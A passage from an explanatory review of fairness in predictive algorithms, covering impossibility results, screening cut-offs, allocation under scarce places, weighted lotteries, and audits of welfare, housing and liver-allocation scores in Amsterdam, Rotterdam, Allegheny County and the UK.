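No predictor could do better, and the room plays no part in the predictions, so Hedden concludes that nobody is treated unfairly because of their room. Yet selection rates, error rates and predictive values all differ between the rooms, even though the base rates are equal. Of the eleven criteria he considers, only calibration within groups is guaranteed to hold in this setting. If a perfectly fair predictor can violate a criterion, that criterion is not a necessary condition of fairness, though he allows that violating it may still be evidence of unfairness.

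Several philosophers reply that people differ from coins in ways that matter. In work summarised in Hertweck's *People are not coins* (2023), Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. A coin's label gives the chance for that particular coin, whereas a person's risk score comes from other people who share some of their recorded features. A careful defendant in a poor neighbourhood therefore gets a score that reflects the neighbours. David Gray Grant calls a related problem "evidentiary unfairness". Disadvantaged people often lack the recorded features that would set them apart, so those who would repay a loan or stay out of trouble struggle to prove it.

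Race and sex also affect people's lives in ways that a randomly assigned room does not. Hedden admits this, but he needs only one fair case that violates a criterion to show that fairness does not always require it. Lazar and Stone can accept that and still hold that unequal accuracy matters where past injustice caused it. The coin example does not settle whether they are right about courts or hospitals.

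Lily Hu criticizes calibration, arguing that a score cannot mean the same thing for every group unless it is perfectly accurate. Among people given a 30% risk of reoffending, for example, one can always pick out a group in which everyone reoffends. Benjamin Eva, who also defends a statistical criterion, answers that people usually care only about socially significant groups, such as those defined by race and sex. This answer requires someone to decide which groups are socially significant.

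### Can equal rates leave every group worse off?

Diabetes screening illustrates the practical case against group criteria. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimated the risk of diabetes for 18,000 people in an American health survey. Earlier research suggested that screening typically benefits people whose risk is above 1.5%, while for others the cost and inconvenience outweigh the benefit. Applying that cut-off to everyone violates two of the criteria, and a developer who wants to satisfy them has to set different cut-offs for different groups.

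| | White patients | Asian patients |
|---|---|---|
| Above the 1.5% cut-off | 76% | 93% |
| Cut-off that screens 85% of each group | about 1% | about 2.5% |
| False negative rate at 1.5% | 1.7% | under 0.1% |
| Cut-off for a false negative rate of 0.7% | 0.9% | 2.5% |

With either pair of separate cut-offs, some low-risk white patients get a test with more expected harm than benefit, and Asian patients with a risk of 2% miss a test that would probably help them. Moving the cut-offs brings no medical benefit to make up for these harms.

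Coots, Linn and colleagues repeat the exercise for lung cancer in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*. With a cut-off of 2%, screening would miss 44% of Hispanic people with the disease, 28% of Asian people, 13% of white people and 10% of Black people. To miss about 15% of cases in every group, doctors would have to raise the cut-off to 2.3% for Black patients and lower it to 1.1% for Hispanic patients.

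But the same review mentions a case in which a gap in error rates may have been a useful warning. The official American criteria, which rely on age and smoking history, miss Black people with lung cancer more often than white people. A risk model that takes race into account produces a small gap in the other direction. This suggests that the official criteria underestimate Black people's risk. Better estimates would help those patients without requiring a separate cut-off.

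The diabetes argument also depends on having enough tests for everyone who would benefit, so it does not work in this form when tests are scarce.

Some people would reject its starting point, perhaps because they think it wrong to base a medical decision on race whatever the result, or fear that doing so spreads the belief that races differ by nature. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues consider this position defensible but want its supporters to acknowledge its downsides. In their data, if the model left out race and ethnicity, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a worthwhile test, and about 9% of white patients would get a test whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

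Developers can also look for a compromise between fairness and performance. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) proved that the best compromises for a wide range of fairness measures all apply cut-offs to people's estimated probabilities, and that these cut-offs can differ between groups. Under some measures, the best rule may include an upper cut-off, so that a bank lends to the applicants in a group who are less likely to repay and refuses those who are more likely to. For instance, one way to equalise predictive values is to make worse choices in the group where the predictions are more reliable. The averages would look fair, but the applicants whom the bank passed over would have good reason to complain.

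### When the base rates are wrong or unjust

All these arguments take the base rates as given. Suppose half the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch all the reoffenders in one group and only three in five in the other. The recorded base rates will be 50% and 30%, as in the example above. Chouldechova's formula still holds for the recorded arrests, but the conflict between the definitions comes from the policing. A score calibrated to arrests would underestimate the second group's offending, and a single cut-off would treat equally dangerous people differently.

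Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that label bias undermines their approach and see no easy solution. They suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe depend less on where police patrol. Label bias also affects predictions of diabetes risk. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model on doctors' diagnoses alone, it underestimated the risk for every group, and most for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. With a cut-off of 1.5% on that score, many people who need tests would not get them.

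Sometimes the base rates are correct and the objection is to what caused them. If past discrimination left Black families with less wealth, a bank that accurately predicts more defaults among them will refuse them more loans. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman calls this "compounding injustice". She argues that it gives the bank a moral reason to decide differently, though other reasons can outweigh it. One possible response is to make the prediction less accurate. Hedden would instead leave the score alone and change what people do with it, or change the social conditions through reparations, taxes or criminal justice reform.

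When the people selected receive help, an accurate score can make up for part of the injustice. If bad housing makes villagers frailer, for example, the score gives them more care places.

### How large is the conflict in practice?

The theorems rule out exact equality, which few people insist on. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a score can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or predictions are nearly perfect. This leaves some room, and Chouldechova's formula gives an idea of how much. Each row below assumes the same PPV and FNR in both groups.

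| Base rates | PPV | FNR | False positive rates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 50% | 60% | 40% | 17.1% and 40.0% | 22.9 points |
| 30% and 33% | 60% | 40% | 17.1% and 19.7% | 2.6 points |
| 30% and 50% | 90% | 10% | 4.3% and 10.0% | 5.7 points |

Tests on real data fit this pattern. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes a study of 18 datasets that allowed small gaps between groups and found many models that were roughly fair by several criteria at once. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites earlier work finding that such compromises become easier as models become more accurate. That is less encouraging for courts, since COMPAS predicted reoffending correctly only 61% of the time. *An Accounting Identity* also shows that the criteria need not conflict when the outcome is a quantity, such as days in hospital, instead of a yes or no.

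A longer list of criteria does not avoid the conflict. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the analysis from particular combinations of criteria to any finite checklist. It also finds that the difference in base rates determines how much predictive information a developer must give up for each gain in fairness. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) instead propose a weaker form of calibration that is compatible with error-rate balance in nontrivial cases. It is less clear whether this would satisfy people who wanted scores to mean the same for everyone.

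Base rates can also change in response to the rule. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who decide whether to comply with a law based partly on how the system will classify them. It proves that a rule can then achieve both error-rate balance and predictive parity, even if the groups start out in very different circumstances. Chouldechova's formula implies that an imperfect rule can do so only by making the groups' base rates equal. This is a mathematical possibility, and it would not help with outcomes that people do not choose, such as heart attacks.

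The effect of imposing a fairness criterion on a real model is hard to predict. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports eight tests in different fields. For one model of student data, a constraint on error rates cut the gap in error rates by 64%, while a constraint on selection rates cut the gap in selection rates by only 9%. For a model of American medical survey data, the constraint on selection rates worked much better, with the gaps shrinking by 81% for selection rates and 12% for error rates. In a test on loans, the original model predicted default for low-income borrowers almost three times as often as for the comparison group. The constraint brought the ratio close to one by making the model predict default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level.

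## What changes when there are few places and people must be ranked?

A developer can reduce a group's false negative rate by lowering the cut-off for that group, but when the number of places is fixed, this raises the cut-off for others. If the care service moves ten more villagers into its top 100, ten townspeople lose their places, and some of them may need support just as much.

The number of places also affects which errors matter. If there are 100 places, improving the order among the first 50 people on the list, or among the last 500, does not change who gets an offer. An error matters only if it moves someone into or out of the top 100, and small errors can do that only for people ranked near 100th. Common measures of accuracy count mistakes anywhere on the list, so a new model can score better on them and still select the same 100 people.

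Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, tested how much influence other considerations have when capacity is limited. In their method, managers choose weights for missed cases, false alarms and gaps between groups, and a program finds the cut-off with the lowest weighted total. If that cut-off would select more people than the service can help, the program raises it to fit capacity. Capacity set the final cut-off in over 80% of the combinations they tested. That percentage depends on the capacities and weights they tried, but it shows that managers could spend months debating weights that have no effect on who is selected.

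### How scarcity widens a gap

When places are scarce, a modest difference in average risk between two groups can become a large difference in their chances of selection. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, describe this with a simple model. Each person has a true level of risk, Z. Within each group, Z follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In their simulations, the average is 0.8 in group A and 0.3 in group B. The service sees only a score, Y, which mixes the true risk with random noise:

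Y = ρZ + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

The score equals the true risk when ρ is 1 and is pure noise when ρ is 0. The service selects everyone whose score is above a cut-off t, so fewer places mean a higher t.

| Cut-off t | Accuracy ρ | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 42.1% | 24.2% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 11.5% | 4.5% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.39% | 0.35% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 4.6% | 3.0% | 1.5 |

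The share of a bell curve beyond a distant cut-off shrinks roughly as exp(−x²/2), where x is the distance from the group's average score to the cut-off. That distance is t − 0.8ρ for group A and t − 0.3ρ for group B. Dividing one share by the other cancels the t² terms, which leaves

ratio ≈ constant × exp(t × ρ × Δ)

where Δ is the difference between the two averages of Z, here 0.5. Because t and ρ are multiplied together, an improvement in accuracy widens the ratio more when places are scarcer. Moon and colleagues conclude that imprecise scores have been protecting the lower-scoring group by accident.

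The last row of the table exaggerates the effect of accuracy in one respect. If the groups are equal in size, the perfect score selects 8% of people at a cut-off of 2, but the noisy score selects only 4%. A service with places for 8% would lower the noisy score's cut-off to about 1.63. The ratio would still be about 1.5, so the main point holds.

The word "exponential" can also mislead. The ratio grows exponentially with the cut-off, but the cut-off rises slowly as the number of places falls. Raising the cut-off from t = 2 to t = 3 removes about nine-tenths of the places and increases the ratio from 2.6 to 4.0.

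### Toronto families and cancer patients

Moon and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two sets of real records. One came from a child welfare agency in Toronto and covered 583 families. A language model classified 37,201 case notes by whether they recorded progress towards the family's goals. A family's risk score was the share of its notes that recorded no progress. This score averaged 0.443 for families served by inner-city teams and 0.385 for the rest.

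The other set covered 135,482 American breast cancer patients. A model that did not use race scored their risk of dying of the disease within five years. For both sets, the researchers simulated a service selecting the people with the highest scores.

| Share selected | Inner / outer Toronto | Ratio | Black / White patients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 78.3% / 73.5% | 1.1 | 83.1% / 73.9% | 1.1 |
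| 25% | 32.6% / 21.5% | 1.5 | 37.3% / 23.3% | 1.6 |
| 5% | 9.1% / 3.2% | 2.8 | 8.8% / 4.5% | 2.0 |

The ratios grow when there are fewer places, as the model predicts. The Toronto figure of 2.8 is uncertain because 5% of 583 families is only 29. To test the effect of accuracy, the researchers added random noise to the scores, and the ratios shrank. That was almost certain to happen, since random noise affects both groups alike. The researchers did not compare a more accurate model with a less accurate one.

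Whether a growing ratio is unfair depends on what causes the gap. Among the cancer patients, 10.7% of Black patients and 5.5% of White patients died of the disease within five years, a ratio of about two. When there were places for 5% of patients, the selection rates had the same ratio. If the places brought extra treatment, Black patients would get them at a higher rate because a larger share of Black patients were in danger. Equalising the rates would move places from higher-risk patients to lower-risk ones. Moon and colleagues use "disadvantaged" as a technical term for the group with the lower selection rate, which here is White patients. They accept that their result does not show whether a particular disparity is harmful.

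The Toronto gap is harder to interpret. Inner-city families may have made less progress, or their caseworkers may have recorded progress less often. In the second case, the shortage of places would magnify a bias in the labels.

Using a ratio rather than a difference also affects the conclusion. Among the cancer patients, the difference between the two selection rates falls from 14 percentage points when the service selects 25% to about 4 when it selects 5%. Moon and colleagues defend the ratio by arguing that all chances are small when places are very scarce, so differences will look small however unequally a service distributes its places. A manager could reasonably ask for both the ratio and the difference.

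They recommend that agencies report the ratio at several levels of capacity before a budget cut reduces the number of places. If the ratio rises steeply, an agency could group similar cases into one band and draw lots within it, or pay for more places.

### More places or better predictions?

In the care service's original table, 200 of the 1,000 people would come to harm without support, and the 100 places reached 60 of them. If 40% of the people just below the line would also come to harm, 50 more places would reach another 20. To reach 20 more without adding places, a new model would have to raise precision from 60% to 80%, which may be impossible with the records available.

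Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two options with the prediction-access ratio:

prediction-access ratio = gain from a small increase in capacity ÷ gain from an equally small improvement in prediction

The gain is the increase in the share of the worst-off whom the service reaches. R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains, measures how well it predicts. If adding one percentage point of capacity lets the service reach 2% more of the worst-off, and raising R² by one point lets it reach 1% more, the ratio of the two gains is 2. The service should then add places rather than improve prediction, unless a point of capacity costs more than twice as much as a point of R².

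Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that, when outcomes and errors follow bell curves, the ratio is at least 1 under three fairly ordinary conditions: the model explains between 15% and 85% of the variation, the worst-off make up between 3% and 50% of the population, and the service has no more places than there are people in that group. Better prediction is most valuable when selection is either almost random or nearly perfect. A service that selects almost at random gains a great deal from a basic model. A service with a nearly perfect model and exactly enough places for the worst-off also gains a great deal from improving the model, because only the last few errors keep it from reaching all of them.

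They checked this on the records of 274,515 German jobseekers, using a model that predicted how long each person would stay unemployed. The model explained 15% of the variation, which is typical for predictions of this kind. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. Interviewing the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells would have found 28% of these cases, and interviewing 25% would have found 56%. Finding three-quarters would have required interviewing about 40%. Across a wide range of capacities, interviewing another 10% of jobseekers found more of the worst-off than raising the share of variation the model explained by ten percentage points.

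A decision tree small enough to print on one sheet reached 1–8% fewer of the high-risk jobseekers than the complex model. An office could make up for that by interviewing a few more people, and its caseworkers could see how the tree produced its answer.

The ratio has to be compared with the costs of adding capacity and improving the model. Adding a point of capacity in a national employment service means many more interviews every year, while improving a model may be a single expense. The ratio also does not count any harm from unnecessary interviews, which is reasonable for job advice but not for fraud investigations or invasive medical tests. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2024), which introduced the ratio, limits its conclusions to services that mostly benefit the people who receive them.

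### Drop-out predictions in Wisconsin

Even when a service's predictions are accurate, it can be hard to show that they help anyone. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System scored pupils in the state's public middle schools on their chance of finishing high school on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) followed about 215,000 of these pupils. Nearly 97% of those the system labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those it labelled high-risk.

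The researchers tested whether the labels changed anything by comparing pupils whose scores fell just on either side of the line between "moderate" and "high" risk. These pupils are almost alike, so a difference in their later graduation rates probably comes from the label and whatever help followed. The high-risk label was estimated to raise on-time graduation by about five percentage points, but the margin of error ran from a fall of two points to a rise of 12, so the labels may have had no effect. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no set instructions for acting on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received.

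Perdomo and colleagues then trained a model that used only facts about schools and districts, such as their budgets and average test scores. Among the 11% of pupils it ranked at greatest risk, 68% graduated on time, compared with 61% for a model that also used each pupil's own records. If extra help raises the chance of graduating by five percentage points for every pupil who is not already almost certain to graduate, helping either group would produce the same number of extra graduates.

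This depends on help working equally well for both groups, and the study did not test any particular kind of help. Choosing by school also misses struggling pupils in successful districts. But it costs less, needs no personal files, and allows smaller classes or better buildings, which schools cannot provide to one pupil at a time. Choosing by school worked in Wisconsin because poverty and low graduation rates are concentrated in a few places. Five schools out of more than 500 accounted for 10% of drop-outs. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) cites a mathematical model with a similar result, in which choosing individuals works better than choosing whole units, such as schools, only if inequality between the units is low and the budget is high.

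The Wisconsin scores also show that a group can be scored more accurately and still be ranked below others at equal risk. The scores overstated the risk of dropping out for everyone, but more so for White pupils. Among pupils who really had an 80% chance of graduating, the predicted chance was about 35% for White pupils and 60% for non-White pupils. The scores were therefore more accurate for non-White pupils, but a school working down the list would have reached White pupils with the same actual risk first.

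### The cost of waiting

A service can often improve its predictions by watching people for longer, but some of them will come to harm in the meantime. Suppose 20 of a city's tenants each have a 50% chance of eviction every year. After two years, about 15 will have lost their homes. By then the housing office may know who the other five are, but it can no longer prevent the 15 evictions.

Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025) show in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* that waiting can make the ranking worse, even though it improves the estimate for each remaining person. People at very high risk are easy to tell apart from the rest, but they tend to drop out of the population first. Those who remain are more alike and therefore harder to rank. In simulations based on an American survey of school pupils, greater inequality in risk favoured acting earlier. So did a larger budget,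 because a service with many places can tolerate some mistakes.

The simulations assume that each person's risk stays constant and that help always works. Shirali and colleagues do not claim that acting early is best in every service. *Waiting Buys Exactly Two Moments* (2026) finds that observations collected during a wait can show how many people are likely to lose their chance of help in the next period. This is sometimes, but not always, enough to determine the best date to act.

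### The price of fairness

Services often have better records for one group than for another. Suppose 1,000 townspeople and 1,000 villagers compete for 100 places, and 200 people in each group need one. The town's records can be used to pick out 100 people, 80 of whom need a place. The villagers' records contain so little information that every villager gets the same score of 20%, so any choice among them is random.

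| Rule | Town / village places | People in need reached |
|---|---|---|
| Reach as many people in need as possible | 100 / 0 | 80 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 / 80 | 32 |
| Proportional fairness | 50 / 50 | 50 |

Equal opportunity requires the service to reach the same share of people in need in both groups. Since a village place reaches someone in need a quarter as often as a town place, the villages must get four times as many places. In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) prove more generally that when two groups have equal base rates and the service can identify more high-risk people in one, equal opportunity gives the other at least as many places per head. So does max-min fairness, which makes the result for the worst-served group as good as possible.

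They define the price of fairness as the number of people in need whom the service could reach without the rule, divided by the number it can reach with it. In the example, the price of equal opportunity is 80/32, or 2.5. The price has no upper limit. Suppose each group has 10,000 members, of whom only 100 are in need. The town's records identify all 100 of its people in need, while the villages' records still don't show who is in need. Equal opportunity would then send about 99 of the 100 places to the villages and reach about two people in need instead of 100, so the price would be about 50.

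Bachmat and Livni Navon propose two rules that limit how many fewer people in need are reached. For two equal groups, proportional fairness maximises the product of the numbers reached in each. Leaving one group with almost nothing would make the product small, but the rule does not require equality. They prove that it always reaches at least half as many people in need as the best unrestricted choice, apart from any error in calibration. The other rule, "achievable" equal opportunity, compares each group's result with what the service could have achieved by giving that group every place. In the first example, this also produces an even split. With m groups, it guarantees at least 1/m of the unrestricted total.

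These are worst-case guarantees, and the price in a real service may be much lower. Calling this a "price" also assumes that only the total number of people reached matters. A villager could reply that the service had a duty to keep proper records for everyone. Better village records would lower the price of either rule, but giving every place to the town would leave the service with no reason to improve them.

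### Drawing lots

If two patients need the same kidney and one has a 51% chance of survival with it and the other 49%, a ranking always gives it to the first. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) argues that this is unfair to the second. The paper draws on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that people can have a claim to a good, meaning that fairness requires giving it to them, and that a slightly stronger claim does not cancel a weaker one. Broome therefore proposes a lottery in which stronger claims bring better chances, here 51% and 49%, so that the patient who loses has at least had a chance.

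Jain and colleagues also argue from uncertainty, since equally accurate models can disagree about particular people. They suggest training several models on different samples of the data. Anyone whom every model ranks above the cutoff gets a place. People whom only some models rank above it enter a lottery, and their chances depend on how many models ranked them that high.

The argument for random selection is stronger when many organisations use the same ranking. If ten employers all interview the same top quarter of applicants, the other three-quarters get no interviews. If each employer instead interviewed its own random quarter of applicants, only about 6% would get no interviews.

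The philosopher Brad Hooker objects to lotteries when claims are very unequal. If two patients need the same kidney, and one has a 99% chance of surviving with it while the other has a 1% chance, he thinks it would be very unfair to let the second patient win. Jain and colleagues accept this and propose partial lotteries. The care service could give 50 places to the top 50 people, then draw the other 50 from those ranked 51 to 150, giving people with higher scores a better chance.

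They tested this on Swiss records from 2003, imagining a programme for the quarter of jobseekers most likely to be unemployed for at least a year. With a strict ranking, 63.3% of those selected stayed unemployed that long. A partial lottery for half the places lowered this share by only 0.8%. Using disagreement between models to decide who entered the lottery sometimes made the drop even smaller.

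A critic can still object that 0.8% of a large programme is a lot of people. Jain and colleagues answer that the loss may be illusory because the scores are so uncertain. This reply is weak because they measured the loss in actual outcomes, and even an uncertain estimate of 51% is a reason to prefer that patient if survival is all that matters. Uncertainty shows that the sacrifice is small, but justifying it requires accepting that people with weaker claims are owed a chance. Lotteries weighted by scores also carry over any label bias in them, though less severely than a strict cut-off does.

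Jain and colleagues do not want lotteries for every decision. They think a court should judge each defendant on the evidence, because defendants are not competing for a limited number of acquittals. They also do not think that inconsistent human decisions can replace a lottery, because human errors often harm the same marginalised groups.

### Need or benefit?

Each of these methods requires deciding what should put someone at the top of the list. The care service ranks people by their risk without support, which is a measure of need. It could instead rank them by how much that risk would fall with support.

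| | Risk without support | Risk with support | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| Patient B | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

Ranking by need puts patient A first, while ranking by expected benefit puts patient B first. If the service had 100 places and had to choose between 100 patients like A and 100 like B, choosing those like A would prevent about five cases of harm, and choosing those like B would prevent about 30.

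The case for ranking by benefit is therefore strong when the aim is to prevent as much harm as possible. Someone who thinks the worst-off have a special claim may still choose A, though few would if support made no difference to A. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes a compromise for hospital beds and scans, in which a patient's priority is the reduction in risk multiplied by a weight for the severity of the condition. A would rank above B only if A's weight were more than six times B's.

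The choice also affects what counts as a good prediction. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues count how many of the worst-off a service finds, while Perdomo's earlier version of the ratio adds up the benefits. In Wisconsin, the pupils selected through their schools were at slightly lower risk than those selected through their own records, and had better attendance and test scores. Perdomo and colleagues think it plausible that the pupils selected through their schools would benefit more from help.

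Ranking by benefit can repeat an existing disadvantage. If carers can visit villages only twice a week, support will reduce a villager's risk less than a townsperson's. Villagers will then rank lower because the service is worse where they live.

Benefit is also harder to estimate than need, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without support. The service has to compare people who received it with similar people who did not, and a strict ranking leaves few such pairs. A partial lottery would create them, because people with similar scores would get places partly by chance. The comparison would provide little evidence about patients at the very top of the list, because they would all still receive support.

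## What was found when systems in public use were examined?

Old records and simulations can show how a score would rank people, but not what happens once staff act on it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency based on five years of real decisions, notes that independent evaluations of public systems in use are still fairly rare. Studies of Germany's employment service, for example, tested models that the service had not deployed. A few systems have been examined more closely, and the most thorough examination was of a model that its owner abandoned.

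### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to an investigator, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to run fewer investigations, find real errors in a higher share of them, and reduce bias.

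The model used 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations that staff had already picked out, so the data had the problem of selective labels. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* adds that over half the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

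Lighthouse, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the model and had the city run tests on the applicants' data. The table shows some results for the first version.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

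The city chose the second row as its test of fairness because needless investigations harm applicants, and it wanted every group to bear that burden equally. The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by that measure, but against Dutch applicants by the last one, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data were worth investigating. Because those rates differ so much, no imperfect model could have equalised every row.

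In 2022 the city tried the model on a year of recent applications, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which organisations rarely do before they bring in a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

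The team then reweighted the training data. Among the cases labelled worth investigating, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and it did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the link the model had learned between errors and the features common among non-Western applicants. Afterwards the two groups had almost the same share of wrongly flagged people, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

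But the gap in the last row of the table grew, and so did a gap the city had not looked for, between full-time parents and other applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that migrant women could still be treated unfairly even if the averages for migrants as a whole were equal.

The live pilot in 2023 covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people to investigators than before, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems.

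The model probably flagged too many people for investigation because half the cases in its training data were worth investigating, which led it to overestimate how common such cases are. A higher cut-off could have corrected this. Nobody has explained why the bias changed direction, but chance may have played a part. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a gap of 22% would mean that it wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. Two groups with the same underlying rate would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time.

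It is also unclear whether Smart Check was less fair than the caseworkers during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced their screening, which left nothing to compare it with, but according to the article republished by the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed each application in parallel. For the audit, the journalists had to trust the totals the city sent them because privacy law kept them from seeing individual records. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

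In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte. Its staff had wanted another year of testing. In March 2022 a council of benefit recipients and advocates had already asked the city to stop, arguing that the method was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

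The decision returned the work to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this hard to accept. As of June 2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. The Municipality of Amsterdam's public register entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, lists the system as out of use. Yet the entry, last edited in September 2025, still says that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process does and judges applications better than staff do.

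Rotterdam had checked its welfare fraud score much less. The score used age, sex, language skills, the length of a person's last relationship and a social worker's view of the person's ability to influence others, according to Global Voices' *If on welfare, better learn Dutch and be a man*. Women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers got higher risk scores. Experts judged the system only marginally better than choosing people at random. Journalists could test the model on anonymised data about residents because the city had accidentally released the training data (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025). Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether the system disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. The city eventually suspended the system. Amsterdam avoided Rotterdam's most obvious mistakes in choosing features, but its first model was still biased.

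### From the VI-SPDAT to Allegheny's score

American homeless services must use some assessment tool to qualify for federal money, and the VI-SPDAT questionnaire became the most common one. Allegheny County found in 2018 that the scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services, and studies elsewhere found evidence of racial bias in the questionnaire. By December 2020 its maintainers had announced that they would phase it out.

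*Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) examined 6,542 assessments of single adults in the county between 2018 and early 2022. On the questionnaire's scale of 1 to 16, Black clients scored 7.5 on average and white clients 8.4. People with the same score were equally likely to enrol in a housing programme, whatever their race, so the lower scores led to less help for Black clients overall.

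When the researchers applied the county's new model to the same period, Black clients scored slightly higher than white clients, 6.5 against 6.3 out of 10. This shows that the two tools give different results, but it is weaker evidence that the questionnaire underestimated Black clients' needs, because the model counts a likely jail booking as a sign of need. If police arrest Black residents more readily, Black clients' scores will rise even if they have no greater need for housing.

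The county switched to the new model in August 2020. Places were scarce. According to the county's *Report on Client Focus Groups* (2020), fewer than one in three assessed households had enrolled in a housing programme the year before, and about 500 were on the waiting list in any given month. The county had commissioned a review from the auditing firm Eticas (2020), which raised few concerns about fairness, but that review came before anyone had used the scores to allocate places. Cheng and colleagues could examine what happened once the scores were in use.

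| | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled, before the switch | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Enrolled, after the switch | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| Assessed with the backup questionnaire | 11.8% | 24.5% |
| Enrolled, among people assessed with it | 15.4% | 30.0% |

The new scores were similar for both groups, and when staff relied on them, Black and white clients enrolled at similar rates. The overall gap persisted mainly because of the backup questionnaire, which staff use when the county's records on a person are poor. The higher of the two scores counts, so a person with thin records gets a second chance to rank high. White clients had thinner records on average, so they seem to have benefited from having worse data, which is unusual.

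Bias in the questionnaire is not the only possible reason. White clients were more often disabled or chronically homeless, and both can affect eligibility. Only 399 people took the backup questionnaire, and the racial gap among them was no longer statistically significant once Cheng and colleagues accounted for eligibility. The pandemic also changed housing services around the time of the switch. People who are enrolled have been accepted by a provider but may still not have a home. The researchers disclose that one of them led the tool's development and another advised on it.

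For about five years, the new model, like the questionnaire, was poor at predicting who would become homeless again. When one person who became homeless again within a year was compared with one who did not, the 2020 version gave the first person the higher score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The 2025 update, which added homelessness to the outcomes, raised this to 68%. In a live test that spring, 19.0% of the people with the new version's top score used a shelter or had contact with street outreach within two weeks, compared with 15.2% of those with the old version's top score and 8.3% of everyone assessed.

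For its fairness check, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services compared who would get priority under the old and new versions. Black people's share hardly changed, but among high-priority families, the share headed by women fell from 83% to 71%. The department still concluded that the update "does not substantially shift the allocation of resources", which is hard to reconcile with that drop. Unlike the 2020 version, the update also included race among the candidate features.

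### A liver score with a five-year horizon

Before 2018, a British patient's chance of getting a donated liver depended partly on geography. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients by need. The national scheme that replaced this system calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for most adults on the waiting list, using 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The scheme aims to gain more years of life from each liver and to reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*.

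The score estimates how long a patient would survive with the liver and without it, then takes the difference. But it counts only the next five years, because the developers did not have longer follow-up data readily available. This invented example shows the effect.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Years alive out of the next five, without a transplant | 3.0 | 1.5 |
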